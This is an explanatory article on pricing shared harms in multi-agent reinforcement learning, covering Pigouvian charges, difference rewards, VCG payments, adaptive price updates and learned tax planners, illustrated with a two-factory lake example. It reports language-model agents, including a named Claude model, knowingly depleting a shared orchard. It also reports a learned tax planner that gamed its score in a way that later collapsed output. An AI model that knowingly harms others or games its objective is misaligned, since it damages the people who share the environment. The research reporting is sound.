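# Pricing shared harms in multi-agent reward design: charges, permits and liability

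## Shared harm and the rewards that leave it out

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several software agents learn at the same time in one environment. Each agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Designers often give each agent its own reward, such as one point for each fish it catches. This reward measures the agent's gain but not the harm it does to the others by depleting the stock.

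Shared harm is damage to a common environment that depends on what several agents do together, such as pollution, overfishing or traffic. Economists call it a tragedy of the commons when everyone overuses a resource they all depend on. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many of the AI safety literature's examples of agents causing collateral damage are variations on this problem.

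Three remedies bring the omitted harm into the agents' decisions. A corrective charge, modelled on the taxes that the economist Arthur Pigou proposed, subtracts from each agent's reward the harm it adds for others. Quotas and tradable permits cap the total harmful activity and divide the permitted amount among the agents. Liability uses an attribution rule to divide the harm among the agents that caused it.

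### Markov games and equilibrium

The standard model of several learning agents is the Markov game, a form of the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A state s describes the environment at a given moment. At each step every agent picks an action, and their choices together form the joint action a. The state and joint action determine each agent i's own reward, rᵢ(s, a), and the probabilities of the next state. In many of these games an agent sees only the part of the environment around it.

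A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into probabilities over its actions. Agent i looks for the policy that makes its expected discounted reward as large as possible:

Vᵢ = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

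Other agents enter this formula through the joint action, which affects both agent i's reward and the states that follow, but their rewards do not appear in it. If agent i's action lowers another agent's reward, the harm affects agent i's learning only if it later lowers agent i's own reward, and that later loss is discounted.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. An equilibrium can be bad for every agent in it. Social welfare measures how good or bad the whole outcome is, and here it means the sum of all the agents' original rewards minus any harm to outsiders. The sum excludes charges and payments because one party receives what another pays.

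### Externality and marginal damage

An externality is an effect of an agent's action on others that does not appear in that agent's own reward. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) takes the idea from economics, where the textbook example is a polluting firm. The firm considers its private marginal cost, which is what it spends to produce one more unit. The social marginal cost also includes the cost of that unit to everyone else, and the externality is the difference between the two. Externalities can also be positive, as when an agent cleans a shared river and its own reward does not include the benefit to others.

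The gap per unit of a harmful activity is the marginal damage, the extra harm done by one more unit. This can differ a good deal from the average harm per unit. A lake may absorb the first tonne of waste with little effect and lose its fish at the hundredth. Whether one more unit is worth having depends on the marginal damage, which for a shared harm depends on what the other agents are doing.

### A worked example with two agents

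Suppose two factories discharge waste into a lake that neither of them uses. Agent 1 chooses an activity level x₁ and agent 2 chooses x₂. Their benefits, which are also their rewards, are

- agent 1: 12x₁ − x₁²/2
- agent 2: 9x₂ − x₂²/2

Agent 1's marginal benefit, the value of a further unit of activity, starts at 12 and falls steadily, to 12 − x₁ at level x₁. Agent 2's marginal benefit is 9 − x₂. The people around the lake suffer a harm of X²/2, where X = x₁ + x₂ is total activity. The marginal damage, the derivative of that harm, is X.

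Without intervention, each agent expands until more activity brings it no further benefit. Agent 1 stops at x₁ = 12, where its marginal benefit 12 − x₁ is zero, and agent 2 stops at x₂ = 9. Their benefits are 144 − 72 = 72 and 81 − 40.5 = 40.5, or 112.5 together. Total activity is 21, so the harm is 441/2 = 220.5, and welfare is 112.5 − 220.5 = −108. Welfare would be higher, at zero, if both agents shut down. The pair (12, 9) is nonetheless a dominant-strategy Nash equilibrium, since each agent's best level is the same whatever the other does.

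The best outcome maximises

W = 12x₁ − x₁²/2 + 9x₂ − x₂²/2 − (x₁ + x₂)²/2

Setting the derivative with respect to each activity level to zero gives two conditions:

- 12 − x₁ = X
- 9 − x₂ = X

Each agent should expand only until its marginal benefit equals the marginal damage. Adding the two agents' conditions gives 21 − X = 2X, so X = 7, x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2. W is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. Benefits are 47.5 and 16, harm is 24.5, and welfare is 39. At this point, each agent's marginal benefit and the marginal damage are both 7.

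The example also shows why it is hard to say which agent did how much of the harm. Expanding the square gives

X²/2 = x₁²/2 + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂

If agent 1 ran at 12 and agent 2 were idle, harm would be 72, equal to agent 1's benefit. Agent 2 running alone at 9 would cause 40.5 of harm and 40.5 of benefit. In either case, the net social benefit would be zero. The whole loss of 108 comes from the last term, the cross term 12 × 9, which is nonzero only when both agents are active.

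### Harm to outsiders and harm the agents share

In the lake example, all the harm falls on people who take no part in the game, but in many other cases the agents who cause the harm also bear some of it. Fishers who empty a fishery, for example, lose their own future catch along with everybody else's. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) state in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that agents in such cases keep taking from the resource as long as their own share of the marginal social cost is smaller than their marginal gain.

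Each factory would still ignore the other's harm if the two drew their own water from the lake and suffered all of the harm themselves, half each. Agent 1's reward becomes 12x₁ − x₁²/2 − X²/4, so it stops where 12 − x₁ = X/2. Agent 2 stops where 9 − x₂ = X/2. Adding these gives 21 − X = X, so X = 10.5, with x₁ = 6.75 and x₂ = 3.75.

| | Harm falls on outsiders, agents left alone | Agents bear half the harm each, left alone | Best outcome in both cases |
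|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 12 | 6.75 | 5 |
| x₂ | 9 | 3.75 | 2 |
| Benefits before harm | 112.5 | 84.9 | 63.5 |
| Harm | 220.5 | 55.1 | 24.5 |
| Welfare | −108 | 29.8 | 39 |

Most of the agents' restraint here comes from each bearing half the harm, but only because there are two of them. When n agents share the harm equally, each counts 1/n of the marginal damage, so a large group behaves almost as if the harm fell entirely on outsiders.

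Whether agents or outsiders bear the harm affects how a designer should count it and whether the agents' scores reveal it. When the agents bear the harm, their rewards already include it, so a designer who subtracts it again from welfare, or charges an agent for its own share, counts it twice. When outsiders bear all of it, the agents' scores don't reflect it. At 12 and 9, both factories earn the most they can, and a designer who watched only the training curves would see complete success. In a fishery, where the agents bear the harm, the damage eventually shows up in the catch.

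### Harvest and Cleanup

Two simulated environments have become the standard tests of shared harm among learning agents. Both are grid worlds in which an agent earns one point for each apple it collects and the agents themselves bear the harm.

In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby. In the version that Perolat and colleagues used, an empty spot regrows an apple with probability 0.1 per step if there are more than four apples within a radius of two squares, 0.05 if there are three or four, 0.01 if there are one or two, and never if there are none. If agents strip a patch, it stays bare until the episode ends, after about a thousand steps. Agents can also fire a "time-out beam" that removes another agent from play for 25 steps.

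*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) studies Cleanup alongside Harvest. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river, and apples in a separate field grow more slowly the dirtier the river gets. Above a certain level of waste no apples grow, and the episode starts just beyond that level. An agent has to leave the apple field and clean the river, which earns it nothing directly. Agents in Harvest do harm by taking apples, whereas agents in Cleanup do harm by failing to remove waste that builds up on its own. Measuring an agent's contribution in Cleanup therefore requires first deciding how much cleaning to expect of it.

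Hughes and colleagues gave a test for whether a game is a social dilemma. Each agent must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and better than when it cooperates and defectors exploit it. Agents must also have at least one of two reasons to defect: "fear", meaning that an agent does better by defecting when few others cooperate, or "greed", meaning that it does better by defecting when many do.

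Perolat and colleagues trained independent agents on Harvest, rewarding each only for the apples it collected itself. They used deep Q-learning, a method in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action. As a check, they first put a single agent on a small map, and it learned to harvest at a sustainable rate. Groups of agents went through three phases. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 episodes, they behaved almost at random, apples stayed plentiful, and the total harvest was close to the highest it would ever reach. In the second, they became good at finding apples and had eaten them all by about halfway through each episode, after which no more could grow. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had in the first phase.

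After about 1,500 episodes the harvest recovered, eventually to slightly above its starting level. The agents had learned to shoot each other with the time-out beam, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment. They had not learned restraint, and when Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents frequently exhausted the apples before the end of the episode. Late in training, a policy that used the beam earned a higher return than one that did not, whatever the others chose, so the equilibrium was for everyone to shoot. This left the group with a lower average return than it could have had, since the average was highest when seven agents did not use the beam.

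Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with a different learning algorithm and found the same failure. Agents that pursued only their own reward did not reach a socially good outcome in either game, even though they were able to learn the necessary behaviour. When the researchers added a penalty for earning more than the others, two of the five agents in Cleanup began cleaning steadily and the group earned a large return.

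Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of these games. They trained seven agents either on their own rewards or on a common reward, the total they all earned. In Cleanup, the mean return was 0 with individual rewards and 970 with the common reward. In the open version of Harvest, the means were 67 and 420, respectively. These scores can't be compared directly with those from the older experiments because the regrowth rates and starting conditions differ.

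A common reward includes every effect on every agent in the game, but it does not always produce the highest return. In the same experiments, agents in Cleanup did best, with a mean return of 1,780, when another agent's apple counted half as much as their own. Guo and colleagues suggest that under a fully common reward an agent has trouble telling which of its actions helped, and can score well while others do the work. In Harvest, by contrast, the return was 283 at the half weight and kept rising up to the fully common reward. A common reward also leaves out harm to outsiders, because their losses are not part of any agent's score.

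All these agents learned from scratch by trial and error, but more capable agents can fall into the same trap. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent language models, without further training, on extended versions of both games. Some rules stayed hidden, and each team of five played the same map five times. The instructions told each agent that only its own score counted and, in Harvest, that a patch eaten bare never grows back. Every team still exhausted the orchard. In Cleanup, for nearly every model, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. For some models this was a sensible division of labour, but four of the eight cleaned less in total and earned less.

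Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. Its Harvest teams averaged 13.5 points per agent, against 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models, largely because its agents waited for apples to ripen and regrow. Its orchards lasted longest in the second trial but died sooner after that, as its agents concluded from experience that the others would take whatever they left. When one Claude agent played among four other models, it kept the river clean even though this lowered its own score, but in the orchard it stopped holding back, noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others". The ranking of the models is uncertain because each game had only three random configurations, but the exhaustion of the orchards is a clear result. Agents knew how the harm arises and still caused it when their instructions gave them no stake in the others' losses.

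## A charge equal to the harm each agent adds

In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou described the "heavy uncharged loss" that factory smoke inflicts on a town by dirtying buildings and laundry. A contract between the factory and its customers can't fix this, since the people who wash the clothes are not party to it. Pigou proposed that the state tax activities whose private return exceeds their return to society, and pay "bounties" for those whose private return is lower.

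In reward design, agent i's reward rᵢ becomes rᵢ − cᵢ, where cᵢ is the corrective charge. A bounty is a negative charge.

### A price per unit

At the best outcome in the lake example, one more unit of activity adds 7 to the harm. Suppose a planner sets a charge of 7 per unit for each agent. Agent 1's reward becomes 12x₁ − x₁²/2 − 7x₁, so Agent 1 chooses x₁ = 5, where 12 − x₁ = 7. Agent 2 chooses x₂ = 2, where 9 − x₂ = 7. These levels maximise welfare, and the agents reach them without knowing anything about the lake or each other.

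The planner has to know much more. Ng and colleagues point out that a Pigouvian tax needs an authority that can determine the unit price of the harm quite accurately and make the agents pay it. That price is the marginal damage at the best outcome, which is 7 here. At the agents' original levels of 12 and 9, the marginal damage is 21, and a price that high would shut both factories. To set the price at 7 directly, the planner must know both agents' benefits as well as the harm.

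The agents pay 35 and 14, or 49 together, which is twice the harm of 24.5. Payments exceed the harm because the agents pay 7 for every unit, and earlier units did less harm than that. The price is 7 because each agent is deciding whether to add another unit, and at a total of 7 the next unit adds 7 to the harm suffered by the people around the lake. If the planner instead charged the average harm per unit, 24.5/7 = 3.5, the agents would expand to 8.5 and 5.5, harm would rise to 98 and welfare would fall from 39 to 2.25. If the planner kept revising the price to match the average harm, it would settle at 5.25, with total activity at 10.5 and welfare at 29.8. The surplus from charging 7 is a transfer and does not reduce welfare. The planner can return it to the agents, as long as an agent's refund does not depend on its own activity.

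If each factory suffers half the harm itself, the right charge is 3.5, the half of the marginal damage that falls on the other factory. Charging the full marginal damage of 7 would reduce activity to 3.25 and 0.25. Welfare would then be 29.8, the same as these agents achieve with no charge.

### The difference charge

A fixed price works because neither agent can change it. If the planner instead bills each agent for its activity times the current marginal damage, xᵢX, a large agent can cut its bill by lowering X. Agent 1 then stops where 12 − x₁ = X + x₁. Total activity falls to 5.25, which is too low, and welfare is 36.1.

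This distortion disappears if each unit carries its own marginal damage. *A Tax-Subsidy Scheme for Efficient Investment in Renewable Generation Capacity* (2024) derives a tax on power generators in this way, by setting the marginal tax equal to the marginal pollution damage and integrating from zero up to the generator's output. For agent 1 in the lake example the integral is

∫₀^x₁ (t + x₂) dt = x₁²/2 + x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − x₂²/2

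The right-hand side, called the difference charge, is the total harm minus the harm there would have been with agent 1 idle. With x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2, the charge is 24.5 − 2 = 22.5 for agent 1 and 24.5 − 12.5 = 12 for agent 2. Its derivative with respect to x₁ is X, so agent 1 expands until its marginal benefit equals the marginal damage, as it did under the price of 7. The planner no longer needs to know the agents' benefits, only the harm function and what each agent did. The two charges add up to 34.5, which is 10 more than the harm, because each agent is charged the full cross term x₁x₂. A budget-balanced rule, like those used in liability, would have to split that term between them.

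The idea entered multi-agent learning in the late 1990s through David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA, who applied it to the whole of an agent's reward. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, start from a "world utility" G, a score for the entire system over all time. Each agent receives

G(z) − G(z with agent i's part set to a default)

where z describes what every agent does. They used zero as the default and named the result "wonderful life utility" after the Frank Capra film, because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed. Later work mostly calls it the difference reward. In the lake example, agent 1's difference reward is 39 − 14 = 25, where 14 is welfare with agent 1 idle and agent 2 still at 2. This is the same as agent 1's benefit of 47.5 less its difference charge of 22.5.

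The second term of agent i's reward does not depend on what agent i does, so any change in its behaviour alters its reward by as much as it alters G. An agent therefore gains from a change if and only if the whole system gains. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form, in which subtracting from G any term that does not depend on the agent's own move preserves this property. A common reward is the case where that term is zero.

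Wolpert and Tumer preferred the difference reward to a common reward because subtracting the second term removes much of the noise that other agents' actions add to G, which makes the reward easier to learn from. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports a test in which each agent repeatedly chooses a night of the week to visit a bar that works best at moderate attendance. Both rewards led to the best outcome, but in one version of the problem, agents with the common reward needed 1,250 weeks to reach it, five times as long as agents with the difference reward. In another version, they needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. A third reward, which divided the total among the agents, did worst.

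### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

A planner who needs to know the agents' benefits to set a price could ask for them, but the agents may have reason to lie. Suppose agent 1 reports that its marginal benefit starts at 9 when it really starts at 12. The planner calculates a best total of 6 and sets the price at 6. Agent 1 then runs at 6 and keeps 18 after paying, compared with 12.5 if it had told the truth.

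The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, removes the gain from lying. Under this mechanism the agents report their values and the planner chooses what everyone does. The argument, as Ng and colleagues set it out, runs as follows:

1. Agent i attaches a value vᵢ(a) to each possible joint action a, and its payoff is this value minus its payment.
2. Every agent reports a value function, which may be false. The planner picks the joint action a* with the highest total of reported values.
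3. Agent i pays hᵢ minus the total that the others' reports assign to a*. The amount hᵢ can depend on the others' reports but not on agent i's own.
4. Agent i's payoff is therefore its true value for a*, plus the others' reported values for a*, minus hᵢ.
5. Since agent i cannot change hᵢ, it does best when a* maximises its own true value plus the others' reported values.
6. If agent i reports truthfully, the planner maximises exactly that sum. No false report can do better, whatever the others say.

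The usual choice for hᵢ is the Clarke pivot rule, which sets it to the highest total value the others could reach if agent i did not count. The payment is then the loss agent i's presence causes the others.

To apply VCG to the lake, the planner has to include the lake's users. Ng and colleagues represent a common resource as an extra agent that takes no actions, and here that agent's value is −X²/2. Without agent 1, the best level for agent 2 would be 4.5, giving agent 2 and the lake's users a joint value of 20.25. At the chosen outcome, 5 and 2, their joint value is 16 − 24.5 = −8.5. Agent 1 therefore pays 20.25 − (−8.5) = 28.75. By the same calculation, agent 2 pays 13. These payments exceed the difference charges because VCG lets the remaining agent adjust to the other's absence, while the difference charge holds it at its current level.

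| Method | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 7 per unit | 35 | 14 | 49 |
| Difference charge | 22.5 | 12 | 34.5 |
| VCG payment, Clarke pivot rule | 28.75 | 13 | 41.75 |

All three lead the agents to activity levels of 5 and 2, which cause harm of 24.5. Under VCG, if agent 1 again claims that its marginal benefit starts at 9, the planner assigns it a level of 3 and its payoff drops from 18.75 to 15.75.

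The pivot rule can also charge the wrong party. Ng and colleagues give the example of a seller who has to pay the mechanism to keep a good they already own, because keeping it deprives a buyer. The lake's users would be in the same position if the rule treated them as ordinary participants. Their presence reduces the factories' benefits from 112.5 to 63.5, so they would owe 49 for having their lake protected. Choosing a different hᵢ for them fixes this without affecting anyone's incentives, but the formula alone does not determine who has a right to what. In the buyer and seller example, the mechanism pays a subsidy under both fixes that Ng and colleagues offer.

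Ng and colleagues extend the mechanism to learning agents. At every step, each agent reports a value for each joint action, the planner picks the joint action with the highest total, and the agents receive their rewards and pay their charges. An agent's value for a joint action is now its expected future reward minus its expected future payments. The guarantee is weaker, because reporting truthfully is an agent's best policy only if the others do so too. The proof holds the others' reports truthful and shows that an agent's expected payoff is again the total value of the chosen action minus a term the agent cannot affect. It then works backwards from the last step to the first. The result assumes that agents know how the environment works, but real learners only have estimates.

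Agents must also make the same assumptions about each other. In one of Ng and colleagues' examples, two agents want to enter a tunnel that has room for one. The treasure inside is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If the first expects to pay 90 and subtracts this from its report, it reports 10, and if the second ignores its rival and reports 90, the mechanism sends in the second, although the treasure is worth more to the first.

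### Harm that lasts

Much pollution goes on doing harm after the step in which an agent releases it. Suppose a unit of pollution does 1 of harm in its first step and 10% of what remains decays at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the harm from that unit adds up to

1 + 0.9 × 0.99 + (0.9 × 0.99)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.891) ≈ 9.2

The right charge at the moment of release is therefore about 9.2. A charge that counted only the current step would be 1 and would miss 89% of the harm.

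The planner could instead bill the agent at each step as the harm occurs. This gives the same incentive only if the agent discounts the future as the planner does and remains in the environment to pay. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would treat the stream of bills as a charge of 5.3. At the original discount factor, an agent that pollutes with ten steps left in an episode would pay about 6.3. Charging the full amount on release avoids both problems and makes learning easier, because the penalty comes right after the action that caused it.

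The sum is simple only because each unit does the same harm whatever else is in the lake. Where marginal damage depends on the accumulated stock, the charge for a unit released today depends on what every agent will release later. Climate economists face this problem when they estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting a little more carbon dioxide. *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* (2018) calculates it with an "emissions pulse experiment", which adds a small amount of emissions to a model in one year and measures the effect on welfare. A designer with a simulator can run the same kind of experiment. On the best emissions path, the social cost of carbon equals the Pigouvian tax, according to *Kernel density decomposition with an application to the social cost of carbon* (2020), which counts 2,786 estimates of that cost in 148 papers.

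The discount rate accounts for some of the disagreement. Rates of 7–9% a year are common in investment decisions and 1–3% in climate models, and some economists argue for zero out of fairness to later generations. *Optimal policies for environmental assets under spatial heterogeneity and global awareness* (2025) derives a tax for several players who share a lasting environmental asset, and this tax also falls as the discount rate rises. The choice of rate matters more the longer a harm lasts. If the harm decays by 10% per step, going from a discount factor of 0.99 to no discounting raises the charge from 9.2 to 10, but if it decays by 1%, the charge rises from about 50 to 100.

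Wolpert and Tumer handle lasting effects by resetting to the default both the agent's action and everything later that the action influences, which they call its "effect set". The resulting history doesn't have to be one that could have happened, so the planner doesn't have to simulate how the system would have evolved without the agent. The planner does have to know which later events to reset. They tested the method on data networks in which each router learned from a rough estimate of its effect set. Compared with these networks, those using ordinary shortest-path routing had costs per packet up to 32% higher, even though their routers had exact information about current loads.

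### Charges and side-effect penalties

AI safety researchers have also proposed penalties for side effects, which resemble corrective charges but measure how much the environment changes, whether or not anyone minds. A typical penalty grows with the distance between the environment's current state and a reference state, such as the starting state. Many versions define that distance by what the agent itself could still do from each state. In Cleanup, where the river starts out polluted, a penalty for departing from the starting state would discourage agents from cleaning it. Because cleaning benefits others, a charge for harm to others would be negative and would reward agents for cleaning.

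*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction, quoting Amodei and colleagues' remark that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it". It adds the expected future return of whoever uses the environment next, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's reward. In one test, an agent cooks with peanuts in a shared kitchen, and the next cook has an allergy. An agent that counted only its own future ability to cook spent one step wiping down the kitchen, and the next cook still could not use it. An agent that counted the next cook's return spent two steps disinfecting it. In another test, a tall agent that counted its own future return put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter agent took longer to reach it.

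The size of the weight also matters. When Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues raised it far enough, the first agent carried extra materials for the second even though it lost more reward than the second gained, and their average reward fell. An earlier version of *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) includes a case where two agents act at the same time and both need a single key. With no weight on the other agent, the first left with the key and the two scored −147 in total. Returning it lowered the first agent's score by 1 and raised the second's by 90, so any weight above about 0.011 was enough to make the first agent return the key, which raised the total to −58. A charge far below the full harm can still change an agent's behavior when the harm is this much larger than what the agent loses by avoiding it.

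These experiments had only one learning agent, while the others followed fixed policies. The method also needs estimates of what other agents value. In some settings, it gives an agent an incentive never to finish its task, because the penalty arrives only at the end.

### Finding the charge while agents learn

A planner who does not know the agents' benefits can still find the right price by adjusting it as they learn. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, propose the update

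pᵢ ← (1 − β) pᵢ + β eᵢ(x)

Here pᵢ is agent i's price per unit and β is a small step size. The planner measures the externality eᵢ(x), the gap between social and private marginal cost, at the agents' current behaviour x. Each update moves the price a little towards the harm the planner currently observes.

In the lake example, the externality is X. If the price starts at 0, β = 0.1, and the agents settle after each change, the price rises to 2.1, then 3.57, then 4.6, closing 30% of the remaining gap to 7 each time. If the planner instead set the price to the measured externality each time (β = 1), the price would go from 0 to 21, both factories would shut, the price would return to 0, and the cycle would repeat.

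Maheshwari and colleagues require the planner to adjust the price more and more slowly relative to the agents' learning. For example, at round k the agents' step size could be k⁻ᵃ and the planner's k⁻ᵇ, with 0.5 < a < b ≤ 1. The agents can then treat the price as nearly constant while they learn. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) adds that frequent changes could destabilise the system and discourage participants.

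The process can come to rest only at the social optimum. At a fixed point, each price equals the externality, so an agent's own marginal cost plus its price equals the marginal cost to society. The agents are also in equilibrium, so none can lower its own cost plus payment. Their equilibrium conditions are then the same as the conditions for minimising social cost, and if social cost is strictly convex, only the social optimum meets them. Updates that follow the gradient of social cost with respect to the price lack this guarantee. Maheshwari and colleagues construct a two-route road network in which nearly all the fixed points of such an update are inefficient.

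The result rests on several assumptions:

- For every set of prices, the agents have exactly one equilibrium, and it changes smoothly with the prices.
- Social cost is strictly convex.
- The agents' learning would converge to the equilibrium if the prices stayed fixed.
- The planner can observe marginal costs at the agents' current behaviour. Where an agent's private cost depends only on its own activity, as in the lake example, the marginal damage is enough.

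Even then, the process may not converge to a fixed point. Maheshwari and colleagues' convergence result also requires that the price adjustment itself be stable and that prices and activity levels stay bounded. They verify these conditions separately for particular classes of games.

Convexity is the assumption most likely to fail in an environment that can collapse. Suppose the harm to the lake stops growing at 100, because by then all the fish are dead. At activity levels of 12 and 9, the marginal damage is zero, so the price is zero and neither agent has a reason to cut back. Welfare stays at 12.5, although activity levels of 5 and 2 would raise it to 39. The difference charge has the same flaw, since neither agent can raise welfare by cutting back alone. VCG avoids it, but only if the planner can search all the joint actions for the best one. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*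 (2025) finds the same problem in congestion games, where a toll based on current traffic can have extra, suboptimal equilibria when welfare is not concave.

More recent methods relax some of the other assumptions. In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026), the planner does not know how the agents learn. It updates the incentives slowly based on their observed behaviour, and these updates still converge to the optimum if the agents' learning tends towards equilibrium. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) covers environments that change over time. The planner learns the agents' preferences by adding small random variations to the incentives, which it phases out. Behaviour converges to the social optimum, and the average loss per step from having to learn the preferences shrinks towards zero. The proof applies only to linear dynamics and quadratic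 costs, so it does not cover games like Harvest. In those games, researchers have instead trained the planner itself by reinforcement learning.

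## Training a planner to set the charges

A planner trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need a formula for the harm. It tries different charges or payments, observes a total score, and moves towards those that raise the score. The main difficulty is that a new charge takes effect with a delay. An agent usually updates its policy only after an episode ends, so the charge has an effect only in later episodes, once the agents have learned from it.

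### Learning through the other agents' updates

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this delay by making the agent that gives incentives calculate how its rewards change what the others learn. The method, LIO, has no central planner. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function that gives rewards to the others.

They tested it on a game called Escape Room. N agents start in a room with a lever and a door, and the door opens only if at least M of them pull the lever, which costs each of them 1. An agent that leaves through the open door earns 10 and ends the episode, but moving when too few agents are at the lever costs 1. Selfish agents stay where they are or walk to a door that never opens. The best total is 10 − 1 = 9 with N = 2 and M = 1, and 10 − 2 = 8 with N = 3 and M = 2.

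LIO repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and pay each other according to their current incentive functions.
2. Each agent updates its policy, using its own reward plus the payments it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own original reward in the second episode, minus a cost for what it paid in the first.

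Step 4 requires knowing how a slightly different payment would have changed the second episode. Let η stand for the parameters of agent i's incentive function, θⱼ for agent j's policy parameters after the update, and Jᵢ for agent i's return in the second episode. The chain rule gives

dJᵢ/dη = Σⱼ (dθⱼ/dη) · (dJᵢ/dθⱼ)

The first factor is the effect of the payment on agent j's learning step. Agent i can calculate it because the payment appears in the formula for that step. The second factor is the effect of agent j's new policy on agent i's return.

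In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's reward by 1, whatever the other does. If the payer gives c for cooperating and d for defecting, one learning step changes the recipient's probability of cooperating in proportion to c − d − 1. The payer gets 2 more when the recipient cooperates than when it defects, so it always does better by raising c and lowering d. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation, although the proof doesn't subtract the payments from the payer's reward.

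In Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best totals of 9 and 8. Ordinary agents ended with negative totals, and giving them an extra "give reward" action worked only in some runs. In Cleanup with two agents, one LIO agent specialised in cleaning the river, while the other collected the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

LIO can only offer bounties, because the rewards agents give each other are never negative. It also penalises agents for giving rewards, and the weight on this penalty needs careful tuning. If the weight is too high, rewards fall to zero before agents have learned to respond to them. If it is zero, agents may reward behaviour that doesn't benefit them.

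*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the incentive function to a central planner. Its method, MetaGrad, uses the same chain rule but maximises the agents' total reward minus the planner's payments. In Escape Room, it reached about 26 with five agents, two of them needed at the lever, and about 40 with ten agents, five of them needed. The planner paid each agent at the lever just over 1. If these payments are treated as transfers and not subtracted, the totals are 28 and 45.

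They also trained a planner by ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats the agents as part of the environment. This planner succeeded in only one of eight runs of Escape Room, and that run used the random seed on which they had tuned the method. The planner's score for an episode does not reflect the payments it made during that episode. A payment of less than 1 also does not make pulling the lever worthwhile, so small changes in payment produce no signal.

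The same kind of planner did better in a simulated economy where agents gather resources, trade and build houses. Agents there earn something at any tax rate, so the planner's score always responds to what they do. MetaGrad did better still, but one of its runs shows how a planner can raise its score with taxes that later reduce output. The planner's objective was productivity multiplied by equality. By episode 1,300 it had found taxes that made incomes nearly equal, which gave it a high score. The most skilled agents then had little reason to work, and productivity fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900 before the planner changed the taxes and output recovered.

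### A learned Pigouvian tax

LOPT, the method of Hua and colleagues, uses ordinary reinforcement learning for the planner and doesn't need the agents' policy parameters. At each step the planner observes:

- the state of the whole environment, which in Cleanup is an image of the entire map
- every agent's action and reward
- the balance of a "bank" that holds taxes it has not yet paid out.

It then sets a tax rate θᵢ between 0 and 1 for each agent, a share δᵢ of the allowances for each agent, and the fraction of the bank to pay out. The shares add up to 1. Leaving the bank aside, agent i's reward becomes

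rᵢ − θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ Σⱼ θⱼrⱼ

The planner's reward is the sum of the agents' original rewards. Its training also includes a balance term, the absolute difference between total allowances and total taxes over the episode, with a weight of 0.95. Without the bank, this term would always be zero, because the shares add up to 1 and the planner would pay out exactly what it collected. Hua and colleagues say the planner should minimise the term, but their training formula adds it to a quantity that the algorithm maximises, so the term needs a minus sign.

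Each tax is a fraction of a reward, so the planner can't tax an agent at a step where the agent earns nothing. In Harvest, for example, an agent that fires the time-out beam harms another agent but earns no reward from that action for the planner to tax. The planner's objective also leaves out harm to outsiders, so the planner would have no reason to tax either factory in the lake example.

In Escape Room, LOPT reached the best totals, 9 with two agents and 8 with three, and the agents finished in one step. The planner taxed the agent that left through the door and paid those that pulled the lever. LIO came close to these totals but was less stable.

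An ordinary reinforcement-learning planner failed in this game in MetaGrad's experiments, and Hua and colleagues did not test LOPT against that planner. LOPT may succeed partly because it redistributes rewards before it has learned anything. A newly initialised network of this kind produces tax rates near one half and roughly equal shares. Suppose agent 2 pulls the lever while agent 1 leaves. The tax takes 5 from agent 1 and refunds half of agent 2's loss of 1, which leaves 4.5 to divide. Agent 1 ends up with 7.25 and agent 2 with 1.75, so agent 2 already gains from pulling the lever. A fixed 50% tax with equal allowances would have the same effect, but the researchers did not compare LOPT with one, so their results don't show how much the planner's learning added.

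In two-agent Cleanup, LOPT came close to the highest possible total reward on maps of 7×7 and 10×10 squares. On the same maps, LIO failed to learn efficient behaviour when agents could turn around, which the original LIO experiments had not allowed. With five agents on an 18×25 map, where apples grew back much more slowly, LOPT outperformed a standard learning algorithm and two methods that build social reasoning or curiosity into the agents.

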